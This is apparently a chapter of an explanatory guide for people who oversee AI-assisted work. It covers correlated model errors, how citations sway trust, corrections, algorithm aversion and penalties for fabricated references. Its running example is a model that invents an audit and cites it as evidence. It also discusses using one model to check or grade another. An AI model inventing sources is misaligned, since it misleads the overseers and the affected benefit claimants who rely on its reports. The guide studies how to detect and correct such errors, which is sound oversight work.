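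*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

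Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures may be responsible. Some models may have seen the outcomes of some questions during training, which could have affected the figures. The models in both studies are now old, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

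Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on a right answer 640 times and on a wrong one about 13 times, so a shared answer is 98 per cent likely to be right. Now suppose the second model also misses half of the 200 questions the first one misses, and gives the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those. They then agree on 700 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so a shared answer is 92 per cent likely to be right. That makes it about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000 and a check costs $150, the shared answer is still worth checking.

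Disagreement is more useful. In the second case the models disagree on 240 questions, and the first model is wrong on 140 of them. If an error costs only $1,000, which puts the threshold at 15 per cent, the overseer can check those 240 answers and accept the other 760, which each have an 8 per cent chance of being wrong. Without the second model, every answer would have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and the overseer would have to check all 1,000.

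Agreement between models is also weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. It is stronger evidence that a reference is real, because an invented title could be almost anything, and two models are unlikely to invent the same one unless something in their training leads them to it. This helps explain why, in Naser's audit, nearly all the references that at least three models gave independently were real.

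A second model is a poor substitute for a person in the 60-item audit too. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. An overseer can measure this overrating by having a person grade some of the same items. Better still, the overseer can give the second model something the first one lacked, such as the text of the benefit rule or access to a library catalogue.

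### How citations affect readers' trust

The calculations so far assume that the overseer's confidence follows the evidence, but experiments suggest that people often trust citations without looking at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions of their own on a website that forwarded the questions to ChatGPT. The site showed the answers with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations were links from a Google search on the answer for some participants and random links from other people's questions for the rest.

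Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. ChatGPT used none of the links to write its answers, because the site found them afterwards.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and they trusted those answers less. They chose which citations to check and may well have chosen the answers they already doubted, so checking may not be what lowered their trust. Checking a citation only meant holding the mouse over its number to see a web address. When participants had checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

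An overseer can guard against this by writing down their confidence in the conclusion before seeing the sources. A colleague or a simple script can remove the citations first. Suppose the overseer writes 80 per cent before seeing the cited audit and 95 per cent afterwards. If the audit turns out to be invented, they would return to 80 per cent and then consider whether the invention also counts against the claim. Ding and colleagues didn't test this precaution, but it at least means the overseer doesn't have to reconstruct what they would have thought without the audit.

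Sources can help readers who open them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. It finds that sources tend to reduce reliance on incorrect answers, probably because they make checking easier, whereas explanations can increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found a problem with explanations in a tool that extracts data from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people judge the answers quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. The overseer should therefore ask for the original passage next to each claim and read it before any explanation from the model.

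A general warning will probably do little. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, describing where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. After the invented audit, a note telling colleagues that "this model invents audits when it can't search" is better than one saying "AI can make mistakes".

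Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which people often confuse. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it without checking. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they can't show which step failed. An overseer can record all three by asking staff whether they had doubts, what they looked up and what they did next.

### Beliefs that survive a correction

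Removing a false source from a report doesn't fully remove its influence on people who have already read it. People keep using information in their reasoning even after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. This also happens when a journal retracts a finding because its data were fabricated. Readers believe the finding less than they did before the retraction, but more than people who never heard of it.

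Distrusting the source is a weak remedy by itself. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave participants a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, about trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the second of two experiments, with 620 participants, the article included invented experts and statistics, such as a professor's research on tax incentives for start-ups, presented at a conference that never took place. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI tools can be biased and invent evidence. Others were told after reading the article that fact-checkers had found its arguments misleading, and were given the main criticisms of the theory.

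The passage about AI lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about economics. The later correction did, though the study couldn't establish that it worked better than the passage. Only participants who received both held views that did not differ significantly from those of people who hadn't read the misleading article. In the first experiment, Spearing and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's own one-line disclaimer, which had no effect on trust or reasoning.

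*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with human sources. Its 292 participants read made-up news stories, including one in which a researcher recommended a blood-pressure drug for menopause symptoms. Revealing that the drug's manufacturer funded the researcher reduced the claim's influence, a direct correction reduced it more, and doing both reduced it most. The paper also describes earlier work by Barnes and colleagues, in which accusing a scientist of misconduct such as past data fabrication reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly, while calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. People may therefore react very differently to an invented audit if they see it as fraud rather than a blunder. The overseer should find out which it was before wording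 a correction.

A correction works better when it replaces the false information with another explanation. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people need a coherent alternative to fill the gap that the retracted claim leaves. For the welfare software, the overseer could tell readers what went wrong and what they can still rely on: "No audit exists. The model invented one because we asked for sources and it couldn't search. Our only evidence of a fault is the department's own test."

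These experiments count any remaining influence as a failure because the claims were false or misleading. But a conclusion supported by an invented audit may still be true, so the overseer wants readers to stop relying on the audit while keeping whatever confidence the department's test and the model's say-so still justify. Asking readers to write down their reasons is a better test than asking only how confident they are, because it shows whether anyone still counts the audit as evidence.

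### Judging the model by whether its claims sound right

People also judge a source's reliability by what it says. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 131 people to rate a person's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading one of that person's claims. In one example, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the average rating by 1.1 points, and expected claims raised it by about half a point.

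Checking unlikely claims more closely is reasonable up to a point, since they are more often false. But an overseer who thinks some welfare software works may look harder for fake references in a report of a fault than in one with a more welcome conclusion. To prevent this, someone who hasn't seen the conclusions can check references chosen at random from both reports.

In a second experiment, 99 other people rated how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. So people treated an unreliable source's word as evidence for the opposite. Olsson's model of trust allows for this, because it includes sources that are usually wrong, but Bovens and Hartmann's doesn't. Treating a language model's word this way is usually a mistake, because a model that invents references is rarely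 wrong more often than right. Its assertion that the software is faulty isn't evidence that the software works. An overseer inclined to believe the opposite of what the model says should check whether its record on similar questions is worse than chance.

### Too much and too little reaction to an error

Some people stop using a tool after one visible mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants predicted how well business students had done or how US states ranked for departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate in every study. In the airline task, people's average error was nearly twice the model's. Of those who saw both sets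 of forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

People may react especially strongly to a fabricated citation because it is easy to recognise as a mistake. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that obvious errors put people off more than equally large errors that are harder to spot. One of their four experiments tested this with a language model on a reasoning task. In the two experiments that compared reactions to algorithms and people, participants avoided a person who made the same blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Misreading a regulation may do far more damage than citing a nonexistent book, but it takes a lawyer to notice the misreading, while anyone can discover that the book doesn't exist.

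Other evidence suggests that people sometimes react too little to an AI's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, but the chance would be worth an average of 45, 35 and 25 cents if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen. Somewhat cautious bids were reasonable, because participants had seen only ten attempts and had to write their own prompts. However, bids fell by only 6 cents as errors rose from one to five, when the success rates justified a fall of 20. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce the bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

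People's reactions also vary widely. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent reported a small drop and 31 per cent a large one. One participant wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Some of those who lost the most trust had only just learned that models hallucinate, so they had good reason to revise more than people who already knew. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines 440 results from 76,142 people, finds a small average aversion to AI that depends heavily on context.

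The best safeguard against either mistake is to measure the alternative in the same way. If the department's staff get 6 per cent of summaries wrong and the model gets 5 per cent wrong, an invented reference is no reason to go back to summaries that nobody checks because a person wrote them. The count should include errors that are hard to spot and weight each error by how much harm it would do.

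Techniques for reducing algorithm aversion aren't much help here, because they can restore trust that a tool doesn't deserve. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments and found that such techniques have a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they change the setting in which people use the algorithm. They suggest that one of the most promising techniques is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. But thousands of satisfied users could all have missed the same invented audits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. Staff may likewise be more comfortable with the model's summaries if they can edit them, but the summaries become more accurate only if staff compare them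 with the rules.

### Lowering trust and imposing a penalty

An overseer who finds an invented audit in a contractor's report may want to reject the whole report, either because they think it is probably wrong or as a penalty to make the contractor more careful next time. The overseer should lower trust by as much as the evidence supports, whoever is to blame, but a penalty makes sense only if it will change somebody's behaviour.

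Suppose a contractor submits references without looking them up, and the overseer finds that every one is real and supports its claim. The overseer has no reason to doubt those references, but may still want to penalise the contractor for not checking them. Now suppose a careful employee checks a reference list, and a faulty program then replaces one entry before publication. The overseer has good reason to check everything else that passed through the program, but little reason to punish the employee.

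The size of an effective penalty also has nothing to do with likelihood ratios. Suppose each unchecked summary has a 4 per cent chance of an error that would cost the department $10,000. The expected loss is $400, so a $150 check is well worth it for the department, but the contractor would pay for the check and the department would suffer the loss. If the department discovers a quarter of the errors, a contractor who cares only about money will check when

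0.04 × 0.25 × penalty > $150

which means a penalty above $15,000. That is more than the damage from one error, because most errors go undiscovered. Raising the discovery rate to one half would bring the figure down to $7,500, so regular audits allow milder penalties.

Penalties can influence the people who choose the tools, write the prompts and sign off the work, and the firms that employ them. Courts have mostly held these people and firms responsible. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges who punish lawyers for fabricated citations treat them as a professional failure to check the work and don't accept the tool's error as an excuse. They also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline tried to treat its chatbot as a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's wrong answer to a customer, even though another part of the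 website had the correct information. A vendor can also respond to lost sales or contract terms by changing how it trains its next model.

Rejecting a memo as a penalty doesn't change the model unless the overseer's decision becomes part of its training. Telling the model in a prompt that an invented reference is worse than a missing one may improve its next answer, but the overseer would have to repeat that instruction in the next session.

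A penalty shouldn't require the overseer to ignore a conclusion that is probably true. If other evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that the software wrongly stops payments, disregarding the report to punish the contractor mainly hurts the people who lose their payments. Withholding a fee punishes the contractor without that harm. The Australian government recovered part of what it had paid Deloitte, which it could do without deciding whether the findings were right.

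Harsh penalties can also make the overseer's evidence worse. An employee who expects to lose their job over one invented reference has a reason to correct it quietly or to hide that they used a model. The overseer would then see fewer reported errors and might mistake this for an improvement. A lighter penalty for people who report their own mistakes reduces that risk, and random audits show whether the number of errors has really fallen.
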